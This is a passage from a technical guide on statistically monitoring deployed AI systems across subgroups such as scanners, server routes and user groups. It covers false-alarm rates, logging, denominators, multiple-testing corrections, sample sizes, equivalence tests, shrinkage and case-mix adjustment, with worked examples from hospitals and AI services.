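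Testing even a short list of subgroups can wear out the people who answer the alarms. A monitor that tests 50 subgroups every week with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 130 false alarms a year. If it also catches two real failures, only about one alarm in 66 will be real, and staff will soon start ignoring the alarms. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners already complain of such "alert fatigue", which they attribute to badly set thresholds and a lack of knowledge about what is normal.

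Their remedy is to combine the alarm with information about the rest of the system. In their example, a shopping site's records show a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. The site may be running a campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor may be holding a sale, or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records. Only the last requires repairing the data pipeline. The alarm is the same in all three cases, but an engineer who can also see the campaign calendar and the pipeline's error logs can tell them apart. Such records help only if someone connects them to the problem, which Anthropic's engineers at first failed to do with their load-balancing change.

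Small subgroups give noisy results, as the 35 cancers on Siemens machines in London showed. Labelling more cases from them helps. If a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 980 from route A and 20 from route B, an operator who instead labels 800 from A and 200 from B cuts the margin of error for B by more than two-thirds and increases it for A by only about a tenth. The operator can then calculate the overall error rate as 0.98 × A's rate + 0.02 × B's rate, so that the extra cases from B do not distort it. Routes are also easier to test than groups of people, because an engineer can send prepared test cases down a quiet route without waiting for customers to use it.

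Some gaps exist because a subgroup contains harder cases. A portable X-ray machine in intensive care is used on very ill patients who cannot stand up, so a tool may make more errors on its images even if the machine works perfectly. A gap alone is therefore not enough reason to blame the machine. Adjusting for case mix can help to separate the effect of the machine from that of the patients. There is still good reason to measure the gap, because these patients receive the wrong outputs whatever the cause, and the hospital may decide not to use the tool for them.

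### Choosing the subgroups

These objections suggest four criteria for choosing a subgroup to test. The source or route could plausibly cause errors, and it has enough traffic for a test to detect them. The harm should be serious enough to justify the work, and someone should be able to act on a bad result. The following table applies these criteria to an imaginary hospital that labels 1,000 scans a month.

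| Candidate subgroup | Mechanism | Labelled scans a month | Possible harm | Remedy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans since a scanner update | Altered contrast | 150 | Missed cancers | New threshold | Test monthly |
| Children's head scans | Tool not approved for children | 3 | Untreated bleeding | Send straight to a radiologist | Check every case |
| Patients with odd record numbers | None | 500 | Missed cancers | None | Do not test |

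The children's scans are too few to meet the traffic rule, but they should still be included. Where a single error could kill, staff can review every case or run prepared tests instead of waiting for a statistically convincing number of injuries. A better reason to drop a subgroup is that nothing would plausibly make the system fail more often there. For example, half of all patients have odd record numbers, so a test of that subgroup would have plenty of power, but nearly every alarm would be due to chance.

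The mechanism rule depends on somebody thinking of the right subgroup. Few people would have proposed "sessions idle for more than an hour" before the Claude Code bug of March 2026. A list of recent changes to the system can help, since engineers traced that bug and several of the other recorded failures to an update. Cost also limits which subgroups are tested. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described comprehensive monitoring as expensive. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Researchers who use demographic groups because public datasets contain them may be doing this, and so may an operator who tests only what the logs record.

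### What the logs must contain

To compare subgroups later, an operator has to record the grouping information when each case arrives. For a hospital, this means the site, the device and its software version, and the version of the AI model. For an online service, it includes the server pool and the interface the request came through. If the model also reads retrieved documents or the results of other programs, the operator has to log where each of these inputs came from. Every record needs an identifier so that staff can attach the correct answer when it becomes known, perhaps years later.

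The log should show what the system actually used, which may differ from what someone intended. A record of Anthropic's intended routing would have put the misrouted requests in the wrong subgroup. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the recorded provider of a model may differ from the real one, because many companies offer models through the same type of interface. The requested model, the model that responded and the server's address may help identify the system in use. These conventions are still changing, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers individual calls to a model, has the status "Development".

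An international standard for AI system logging is also on its way. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 and connects it with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically.

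Different parts of a system often keep separate logs, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to monitoring. They also note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that timestamps combined with details of activity can reveal who a user is. A scanner's model number is harmless by itself, but scoring the scan still requires a diagnosis, so grouping by source removes the need for only one kind of sensitive record.

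### Requests, users and sessions

A failure rate can change greatly depending on the denominator. Anthropic's misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but about 30% of Claude Code users over the whole episode. The invented example below keeps the number of faulty requests the same and changes only who receives them.

| | Faults scattered among users | Faults concentrated on a few users |
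|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests, of 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Affected sessions, of 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| Affected users, of 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Faulty requests per affected user | 1 | 10 |

Engineers looking for a bad server need the fault rate per request. The rate per user shows how many people the fault reached, but it can only rise as the period gets longer, so it means little without the dates it covers. The rate per session is often the best indicator of whether people could finish what they were doing. Faults concentrated in a few users also provide less statistical information than their number suggests, since 100 faulty requests from ten users are closer to ten independent observations than to 100.

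Hospitals can likewise count errors per image, per exam or per patient. The tool that Brown-Mulry and colleagues tested scores each image, and they gave each exam the highest of its image scores. If each healthy exam has four images, each with an independent 2% chance of a false positive, about 8% of healthy exams will be flagged (1 − 0.98⁴). A supplier could therefore correctly quote a false-positive rate of 2% per image while a hospital correctly finds 8% per exam.

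Denominators are easy to get wrong. Bajaj proposes a "failure budget" that allows one failure per 1,000 requests for decisions such as credit approval, with each severe failure counting as up to three. In the worked example, failures with a total weight of five occur in 100,000 requests. That is 0.05 per 1,000, or 5% of the budget, but Bajaj's table gives 50% and a warning.

### Assignment to a route and exposure to its fault

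Some people who use a faulty route never receive a faulty input. For instance, a company's chatbot may search a library that contains one corrupted document, which most questions will never retrieve. The failure rate among all users assigned to the route can then be low, even if the chatbot answers wrongly every time it reads that document.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured both rates for data agents, AI programs that answer questions about tables by running code and other tools. Their software intercepted a tool's result and changed it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The original table stayed intact, so an agent that checked could still find the right answer. In one experiment, they ran an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on 58 numerical tasks in the faulty setting. It received a corrupted result in 40 of them, and in eight of those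 40 it adopted the wrong answer without checking or noticing a problem. The two rates are linked:

share of assigned runs that fail this way = share exposed × failure rate when exposed

Here that is 40/58 × 8/40 = 8/58, or 69% × 20% ≈ 14%. The first factor is how often the fault gets through, and the second is how often the agent fails when it does. Engineers can reduce the first by repairing the tool and the second by making the agent check its results.

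Tao and Yin also ran three agent frameworks with a GPT model on 118 tasks each. The counts of wrong answers in this table were calculated from their published rates.

| Framework | Assigned | Exposed | Adopted wrong answer unchecked | Rate if assigned | Rate if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 118 | 101 | 38 | 32% | 38% |
| smolagents | 118 | 87 | 46 | 39% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 118 | 101 | 27 | 23% | 27% |

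The gap between smolagents and LangGraph is seven percentage points by assignment and 15 by exposure. Tao and Yin caution against ranking agents by exposure rate, because each agent's choice of tools affects which tasks expose it. The 87 tasks that exposed smolagents may have been harder or easier than the 101 that exposed LangGraph. All three agents were assigned the same 118 tasks, so the assignment rates allow a fairer comparison. Medical researchers often analyse trials by assigned treatment, whether or not patients took it, for much the same reason.

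Exposure is also hard to record correctly. When Tao and Yin audited 3,319 logged corruptions from their experiments, they flagged 204 as defective. Some had changed the wrong number, and others had left the value effectively the same, for example by turning 0 into −0.0. Excluding the flagged events raised the exposed failure rate for smolagents from 53% to 55%.

Tao and Yin knew which results were wrong because they had planted the errors and kept both versions of every result. The operator of a real system doesn't know this when a fault begins, and at first can usually calculate only the rate by assignment. To calculate the rate by exposure, engineers must first find the faulty input and then search the logs for every case that received it, which they can do only if the logs recorded where each input came from.

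## How is a difference between known subgroups tested?

A tester with a batch of labelled cases may want to test whether the system performs worse on a subgroup than on the rest, worse than it did on that subgroup before release, or worse than a fixed standard allows. Each question needs its own null hypothesis, and the answers can differ even on the same batch.

The tests described here are for one fixed batch, analysed once. An operator who repeats them every week and stops at the first alarm will exceed the tests' stated false alarm rate, and needs methods designed for continuous monitoring.

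The labelled cases should also be a random sample of the subgroup. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew non-random samples from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which users rated the replies. Rejected replies were about twice as likely as others to be sampled, as might happen at a company that reviews conversations mainly after complaints. The estimates of average satisfaction were biased, and larger samples did not remove the bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

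### Three questions about one route

Suppose route A has 490 errors in 9,800 labelled cases (5%) and route B has 20 in 200 (10%). Before release, testers sent 400 cases down route B and found 12 errors (3%). The operator has agreed to tolerate a rise of two percentage points since release and has set a maximum error rate of 8% for any route.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Measured on route B | p-value |
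|---|---|---|---|
| Is B worse than the rest? | B's error rate equals A's | 10%, against 5% on A | 0.0015 |
| Is B worse than before release? | B's error rate has risen by two points or less | 10%, up from 3% | 0.014 |
| Is B below the standard? | B's error rate is 8% or less | 10%, against a limit of 8% | 0.15 |

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this unfavourable to the null hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. Testers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, route B is worse than route A and has declined by more than the tolerance, but the batch does not show that route B breaches the 8% limit.

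The last two hypotheses follow the position paper by Dolin and colleagues, which states them in terms of performance, so higher values are better. The test for decline uses the M₀, M₁ and τ introduced earlier. For the fixed standard, the null hypothesis is M₁ ≥ τ_spec, where τ_spec is the lowest acceptable performance, here an accuracy of 92%. Factories have long had to check whether their rate of faulty goods meets a standard. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* bases its test on the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of defective items in a random sample.

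Each comparison can miss a serious failure. If a bad model update raises the error rate to 15% on every route, comparing the routes will not reveal the problem. If a scanner has given poor results since before release, a test for decline will not find the fault, and a scanner bought after release has no earlier results to compare. A route that falls from 99% to 93% accuracy still meets a fixed standard of 92%. An operator who can run only one test should probably choose the fixed standard for a dangerous task, because wrong outputs harm patients whether or not other patients receive them too. Comparing routes is more useful for finding a fault that engineers can repair.

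### The two-proportion test

To compare routes A and B, the tester first assumes that they have the same error rate and estimates it from all the cases together: 510 ÷ 10,000 = 5.1%. The next step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two routes would typically vary by chance. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives z:

z = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ √(0.051 × 0.949 × (1/200 + 1/9,800)) ≈ 0.05 ÷ 0.0157 ≈ 3.18

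If the routes were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.15% of the time, so p ≈ 0.0015. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from route B, so even with a million labelled cases from route A, z would be only about 3.24.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this kind of test for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, comparing each subgroup with all the cases outside it. This is usually better than comparing a subgroup with the overall average, because that average includes the subgroup itself.

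The calculation treats the binomial distribution as a normal, bell-shaped curve. Dolin and colleagues give the common rule that this is acceptable when the sample is large enough to expect at least five errors and five correct answers. Route B easily meets this rule, with about ten expected errors. Yet Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives p ≈ 0.005, more than three times the value from the normal approximation. Either result is convincing if route B is the only subgroup tested, but the difference matters more when the tester has to apply a stricter limit on p.

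### Correcting for many subgroups

If an operator runs independent tests on 40 healthy subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 40, so each p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across all the tests to 5% or less, however the subgroups overlap. Route B's p-value of 0.0015 is slightly above the limit, although its measured error rate is twice that of route A.

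Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/40 of 0.05, the next with 2/40 of 0.05, and so on. The tester finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that subgroup and every subgroup before it. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values of the 40.

| Rank | Subgroup | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
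|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanner 7 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | Route B | 0.0015 | 0.00250 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | Hospital 12 | 0.0031 | 0.00375 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | Scanner 3 | 0.0120 | 0.00500 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | Hospital 4 | 0.0200 | 0.00625 | 0.00125 |

The operator would report scanner 7, route B and hospital 12 under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, but only scanner 7 under Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, limiting only the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported subgroups that are false alarms. If the operator used it on many separate batches, the share of false alarms per list would average no more than 5%, counting an empty list as 0%. A particular list could still contain several false alarms. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones, but heavily overlapping subgroups may need a stricter version.

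Under this method, the result for one subgroup depends on the others. If route B had the smallest p-value and no other subgroup came close to its limit, route B's limit would be 0.00125, as under Bonferroni, and its p-value would be too high. The method helps most when several subgroups are failing at once. The result also depends on the test used. With Fisher's p-value of 0.005 for route B, only scanner 7 would remain on the list. The tester should therefore choose the test and the correction before seeing the results.

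Benjamini-Hochberg suits an operator who will follow each report with a quick check, such as labelling another 200 cases. Bonferroni makes more sense if the operator will respond to a report by shutting down a route or withdrawing a product.

A single test of all the subgroups together avoids the need for a correction. NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* describes a chi-square test of whether several suppliers or production runs share one defect rate. The test does not identify which subgroup differs, however, and it can miss a failure confined to one. With 40 subgroups, the chi-square total must exceed about 54.6 to be significant at the 5% level. If 39 are working normally, chance alone contributes about 38 on average and route B adds about 10, so the total of about 48 would not be significant.

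### How many labelled cases are enough?

To plan a test, the operator has to choose the smallest failure worth detecting. NIST sets up the calculation with a known rate p₀, a change to detect, a significance level and the desired power. If route B should have an error rate of p₀ = 5% and the operator wants to detect a rate of p₁ = 10%, the approximate number of cases is:

n = [(a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

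Here a depends on how strict the test is and b on its power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a = 1.96 and b = 0.84, so n ≈ 185. With the Bonferroni correction for 40 subgroups, a rises to 3.23 and n to about 365, which nearly doubles the number of labels needed from each subgroup. Smaller failures take many more cases to detect. If the subgroup's error rate were 7% instead of 10%, the test would need about 1,030 cases even without a correction.

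If route B carries 2% of traffic and the operator labels 1,000 randomly chosen cases a month, collecting 185 route B cases takes about nine months, and collecting 365 takes a year and a half. Labelling extra cases from route B, as described earlier, is much faster.

Only cases with the disease count towards the total when measuring sensitivity. In the US mammography study by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, about eight in every 1,000 exams were cancer cases, so it would take about 22,000 exams to get 185 cancer cases.

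### Why "no significant gap" does not mean safe

Suppose a new scanner has produced 20 labelled cases with one error. Its observed error rate is 5%, the same as for the other scanners, so no test will find a difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%, so the scanner's true error rate could be four times as high as the others'.

That interval uses the Wilson method, which works reasonably well in small samples. The textbook method, the Wald interval, gives −5% to 15% for the same scanner, which includes impossible negative values and has a much lower upper limit. Anglin (2026) simulated both methods in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. When a system was highly accurate and the sample had fewer than 50 cases, nominal 95% Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some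 settings 60% or less. The Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data before applying the textbook formula, contained the true value close to 95% of the time or more.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant p-value is compatible with both equal performance and a test too weak to find the difference. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) detected no difference between patient groups in how often a model missed people who would soon return to hospital. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone.

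This is a problem for the tests that Dolin and colleagues propose. In both, the null hypothesis is that performance is acceptable, and the tester "accepts" it unless the data show otherwise. Dolin and colleagues describe their test for decline as "particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance", but it can't do that, because a hospital that labels almost no data will almost always pass. The test is suitable for raising alarms, where somebody needs evidence before interrupting a service.

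To show that a subgroup is safe, the tester has to reverse the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the error rate, or the gap, is at or beyond the tolerance. The subgroup passes only if the data contradict this. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses such a test for price differences between groups of people, so a company must provide evidence that its gap is within tolerance. Statisticians call this equivalence testing when a gap in either direction matters, and non-inferiority testing when only worse performance matters. Non-inferiority testing is usually the right choice for a scanner or a server pool. *Suitability Filter* (2025) applies it to deployed classifiers, with the null hypothesis that accuracy on the user's data is worse than on the test data by more than a set margin.

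The table below shows both kinds of test for a tolerance of 10% errors. Each test has a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion when the true error rate is exactly 10%.

| Labelled cases | Errors that show the rate is below 10% | Errors that leave it undecided | Errors that show the rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not possible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 200 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 27 | 28 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 84 | 85 to 116 | 117 or more |

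A route cannot pass on 20 cases, even with no errors, because a route with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 attempts. Passing takes at least 29 cases without an error. A route with a true error rate of 5% has only about a 23% chance of achieving that, so in practice an operator needs far more cases. With 200 cases, such a route passes about 80% of the time.

The two tests lead to different decisions in the middle column. Under an alarm test, the operator keeps using an undecided route, whereas under a tolerance test the operator does not yet approve it. Failing a tolerance test does not prove that a route is dangerous. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026), which develops a similar test for clinical trials, notes that failure to show consistency may reflect limited information, especially in small subgroups. A hospital could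 reasonably require a new scanner to pass a tolerance test before relying on it, and use an alarm test afterwards.

Tolerance tests also handle very large samples better. If a chatbot company scores a million requests on each of two routes and finds error rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, the difference is highly significant (z is about 6.4). Few users would notice it, though, and a test with a tolerance of one percentage point would easily pass the second route.

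The operator must set the tolerance before seeing the data, or they may be tempted to choose one that the route already meets. The tolerance should reflect how much harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot determine. The guide for engineers suggests using the largest difference the tester would be willing to call "the same". The tester then calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies within the tolerance. For routes A and B, the measured gap is five points, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 9.2. If the tolerance is three points, the data show that a gap exists but not whether it is acceptable, because the interval excludes zero but includes values both below and above three.

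### Shrinkage

Raw error rates from small subgroups vary a lot by chance. If an operator ranks 40 scanners by raw error rate, those with the fewest cases tend to appear at both the top and the bottom, mostly for this reason. Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling each subgroup's rate towards a value estimated from the other subgroups, usually more strongly when the subgroup has few cases.

Suppose a scanner has three errors in 20 cases, a raw rate of 15%, and experience with other scanners suggests a rate of about 5%. The operator decides to give that experience the same weight as 80 cases, which at 5% would contain four errors. The combined estimate is:

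(3 + 4) ÷ (20 + 80) = 7%

The scanner's own data receive 20% of the weight and the prior experience 80%. Kawano and colleagues give the general rule that the weight on a subgroup's own data is σ² ÷ (σ² + d), where σ² measures how much true performance varies between subgroups and d measures the random error in this subgroup's result. As more labels arrive, d falls and the estimate moves towards the raw rate. A prior worth 80 cases at 5% assumes that the scanners' true error rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points.

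Herlihy and colleagues compared several kinds of shrinkage on US hospital records of patients with diabetes. They trained a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days. They then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from a pool of 73,988 admissions, so they could check each estimate against the result for the full pool. They divided each sample into 32 groups by age, sex and race or ethnicity, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

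One version of the James-Stein estimator moves every group's rate the same fraction of the way towards the overall average. The empirical Bayes estimator also sets this fraction from the data, but makes it larger for smaller groups. Structured regression predicts each group's performance from its characteristics, such as age, and departs from that pattern for a group only when the data support doing so. An operator could use scanner make, hospital and software version as the characteristics.

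All three were substantially more accurate than the raw rates across six performance measures, with the largest improvement in the small groups. The differences among the three were small, though structured regression tended to be best for small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally better for large ones. Structured regression also had the advantage of reliable confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw rates.

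Newer results suggest that much of the benefit depends on having other information about the subgroups. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task, using about 27 labelled answers for each. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points with their best method, which also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and the way the tasks were grouped into benchmarks. With less informative data about earlier models, the error was still 7.0 to 7.2 points.

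They also treated the PRISM conversations as the traffic of a single service that sends users to 21 language models, which is close to the problem of comparing exposure routes. They divided each model's traffic by three types of conversation, giving 63 subgroups, and estimated average satisfaction in each on a scale of 1 to 100. A method that combined shrinkage with ratings by an AI judge and details of the conversations cut the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of subgroups with the least precise data, the average width of the confidence intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

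Estimates that are accurate on average can still miss the one subgroup that has failed. Suppose an operator has 20 cases per subgroup, uses the same prior as before, and raises an alarm whenever a subgroup's estimated error rate reaches 10%.

| | Raw rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed for an alarm | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 5% | 26% | 0.03% |
| Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 30% | 99% | 58% |

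Shrinkage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses a disastrous failure 42% of the time. The earlier rule of raising an alarm at four errors is a better compromise here, because it catches such a failure 89% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1.6%.

The problem comes from the prior, which gives almost no probability to a true error rate of 30%. That may be right for ordinary differences between working scanners, but it is wrong for a scanner with a corrupted software update. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports a similar problem in educational assessments, where heavy shrinkage increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups they borrowed from. An operator should be most cautious about shrinkage just after a change that could have caused failures in only one subgroup.

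Other priors can reduce the risk. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for subgroups in clinical trials, including a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most differences strongly towards zero but leaves a few large ones mostly unchanged. In the paper's simulations, every shrinkage method had a lower average squared error than the raw estimates, and shrinkage was better at identifying a subgroup in which the treatment did not work. The models that shrank all subgroups together were the most accurate, but they had slightly more bias and less reliable intervals.

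It is sensible to base alarms on the raw counts and use shrunk estimates to rank subgroups and judge the size of a problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise uses shrinkage as a secondary analysis for small subgroups. Readers should see both the raw count and the shrunk estimate, because "7%" alone doesn't show that three of the scanner's 20 outputs were wrong.

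### Repeated cases from one user or machine

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent, but cases from the same user or machine often are not. If a speech recognizer handles one person's accent poorly, it will probably make mistakes in most of that person's recordings, so the tenth recording adds little information beyond the first nine.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of equal size, it is approximately:

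design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of cases from each user, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same user, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by the design effect.

Suppose route B's 200 cases came from 20 users with ten cases each, and ρ is 0.1, the level Anglin used in simulations. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the 200 cases carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. z falls from 3.18 to about 2.3, and the p-value rises from 0.0015 to about 0.02, well above the Bonferroni limit. If ρ were 0.5, the cases would carry only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the p-value of about 0.17 would not be significant even without a correction.

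Tests with few users need a further adjustment, because the data provide little information about how much users differ. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people with about 30 texts each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. A correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

The effect can be large in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of scores on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. It was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 when the calculation allowed for shared passages. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP provided only about as much evidence as a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment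 increased the standard error by only 10%, so a tester has to measure the effect rather than assume a standard correction.

Ignoring repeated cases can also change a study's conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers to test whether the errors of five commercial speech recognizers varied by race and gender. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that particular combinations of race and gender affected errors beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged each speaker's results first, that evidence disappeared, but the separate effects of race and gender remained.

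Whether repeated cases from one machine are a problem depends on what the tester wants to know. For a hospital checking whether its own scanner is failing, 200 patients scanned on it are 200 useful observations. A supplier who wants to know whether that scanner model fails everywhere has to learn how machines differ, and 200 scans from one machine provide almost no information about that.

The best remedy is to collect cases from more users or machines. If only 200 cases can be labelled, one case from each of 200 users is much more informative about the route than ten from each of 20. Similarly, in a prepared test, an engineer who sends each of 20 prompts down a route ten times has 200 outputs but only 20 prompts, and should average the results for each prompt before calculating a standard error. Repetition still has some value when outputs vary by chance. In an example by Miller where prompts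 varied widely in difficulty, collecting four answers to each prompt instead of one halved the variance of the average score, as doubling the number of prompts would have done.

With prepared tests, the engineer can also compare two routes more precisely by sending the same prompts through both and analysing the difference for each prompt. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and the mathematics is the same for two routes. If the scores on the two routes have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap, so the engineer needs only half as many prompts for the same precision. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

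## Is the gap caused by the route or by the cases that arrive through it?

Suppose a hospital uses one AI tool with two scanners. The tool makes errors on 4% of easy cases and 14% of hard ones, whichever scanner took the image. Staff send the sickest patients to the old scanner, so 60% of its cases are hard, compared with 20% on the new one. For 1,000 cases from each scanner, the tool makes 100 errors on images from the old scanner and 60 on images from the new one.

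| | Easy cases | Errors | Hard cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 400 | 16 | 600 | 84 | 10% |
| New scanner | 800 | 32 | 200 | 28 | 6% |

The four-point gap is statistically significant, but it comes from case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases each scanner receives. The scanners are otherwise the same.

An analyst can remove the effect of case mix by standardising the results, which means applying each scanner's error rates for easy and hard cases to the same mix. If 40% of cases were hard, both scanners would have an error rate of 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%, and the gap would disappear.

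Standardising works only if the hospital has recorded what makes a case hard. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for comparing results of joint replacements, warns that hospitals usually measure only a few of the factors that matter. Adding factors creates another problem, because some combinations of them will contain no patients. *Direct risk standardisation* examined 146 English hospitals and found empty combinations in every one. The paper's alternative method, which standardises by predicted risk, changed some rankings greatly. Two of the eight hospitals with the worst death rates under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one.

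### When adjustment hides a real fault

The same table could come from a hospital with a broken scanner. Suppose each scanner receives 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, but a worn part in the old scanner blurs half of the easy images. The tool makes errors on 14% of the blurred images. The hospital's software grades difficulty from the image, so it records these 400 cases as hard. The log for the old scanner now shows 400 easy cases and 600 hard ones, with error rates of 4% and 14%, as before. Standardising removes the gap again, although the scanner causes 40 extra errors in every 1,000 cases.

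The analyst should adjust for facts settled before the case reached the route, such as the patient's age or the reason for the scan. Image quality is a poor choice because the scanner affects it.

*Incidence and Variation of Discrepancies in Recording Chronic Conditions* found that Australian hospitals record long-term illnesses inconsistently, which could bias comparisons between them. A hospital that leaves out many illnesses makes its patients look healthier than they are, so adjusting for patients' health makes its results look worse than they should. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", the mistake of blaming any gap that remains after adjustment on quality of care.

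Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how inaccurate adjustment can be, using a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will not renew. When recent labels are missing, engineers can estimate the model's current performance by reweighting old labelled cases to resemble today's inputs, much as an analyst standardises for case mix. The researchers simulated two changes that made customers look less active. In one, more customers really were less active. In the other, the software failed to match half of the records with listening data and filled in zeros. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

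| What changed | Error if engineers assume no change | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Software recorded false zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Reweighting worked very well when the customers had really changed, but it was worse than doing nothing when the zeros were false. Many customers with false zeros were still listening and likely to renew, whereas the old customers with real zeros were likely to leave.

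To address this, the researchers introduce the same recording fault into the old labelled data and reweight using only variables that the fault did not affect. When they simulated missing values in the streaming data, this reduced the average error in the F1 estimate from about 0.10 with ordinary reweighting to 0.07. However, engineers must already know about the fault to use this method, and the researchers assumed that they did in the main experiments.

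### Splitting a change into covariate and outcome shift

An analyst can also ask how much of a change in performance comes from covariate shift (different inputs arrive) and how much from outcome shift (the same inputs go with different correct answers). For a subgroup A, the formula is:

E₁[ℓ | A] − E₀[ℓ | A] = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

Here 0 is the old setting and 1 the new one, E is an average over the cases in a setting, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for each kind of input in the old and new settings. The part in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, because it keeps the old error rates and changes only the cases. The last term is the effect of outcome shift.

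For example, suppose a tool moves from a hospital where 20% of cases are hard to one where 60% are. At the new hospital it still makes errors on 4% of easy cases, but its error rate on hard cases rises from 14% to 19%. The overall error rate rises from 6% to 13%. With the old error rates and the new mix of cases, it would have been 10%, so covariate shift accounts for four percentage points of the rise and outcome shift for three.

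The split depends on which case mix the analyst uses to compare the error rates. The formula uses the new hospital's mix, but the old hospital's would be just as reasonable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a shared mix that gives most weight to cases common in both settings, because nobody can compare error rates for a kind of case that one setting never receives. In this example, the shared mix has 36% hard cases.

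| Case mix used to compare error rates | Covariate shift | Outcome shift |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital (60% hard) | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Shared (36% hard) | 5.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Old hospital (20% hard) | 6.0 points | 1.0 point |

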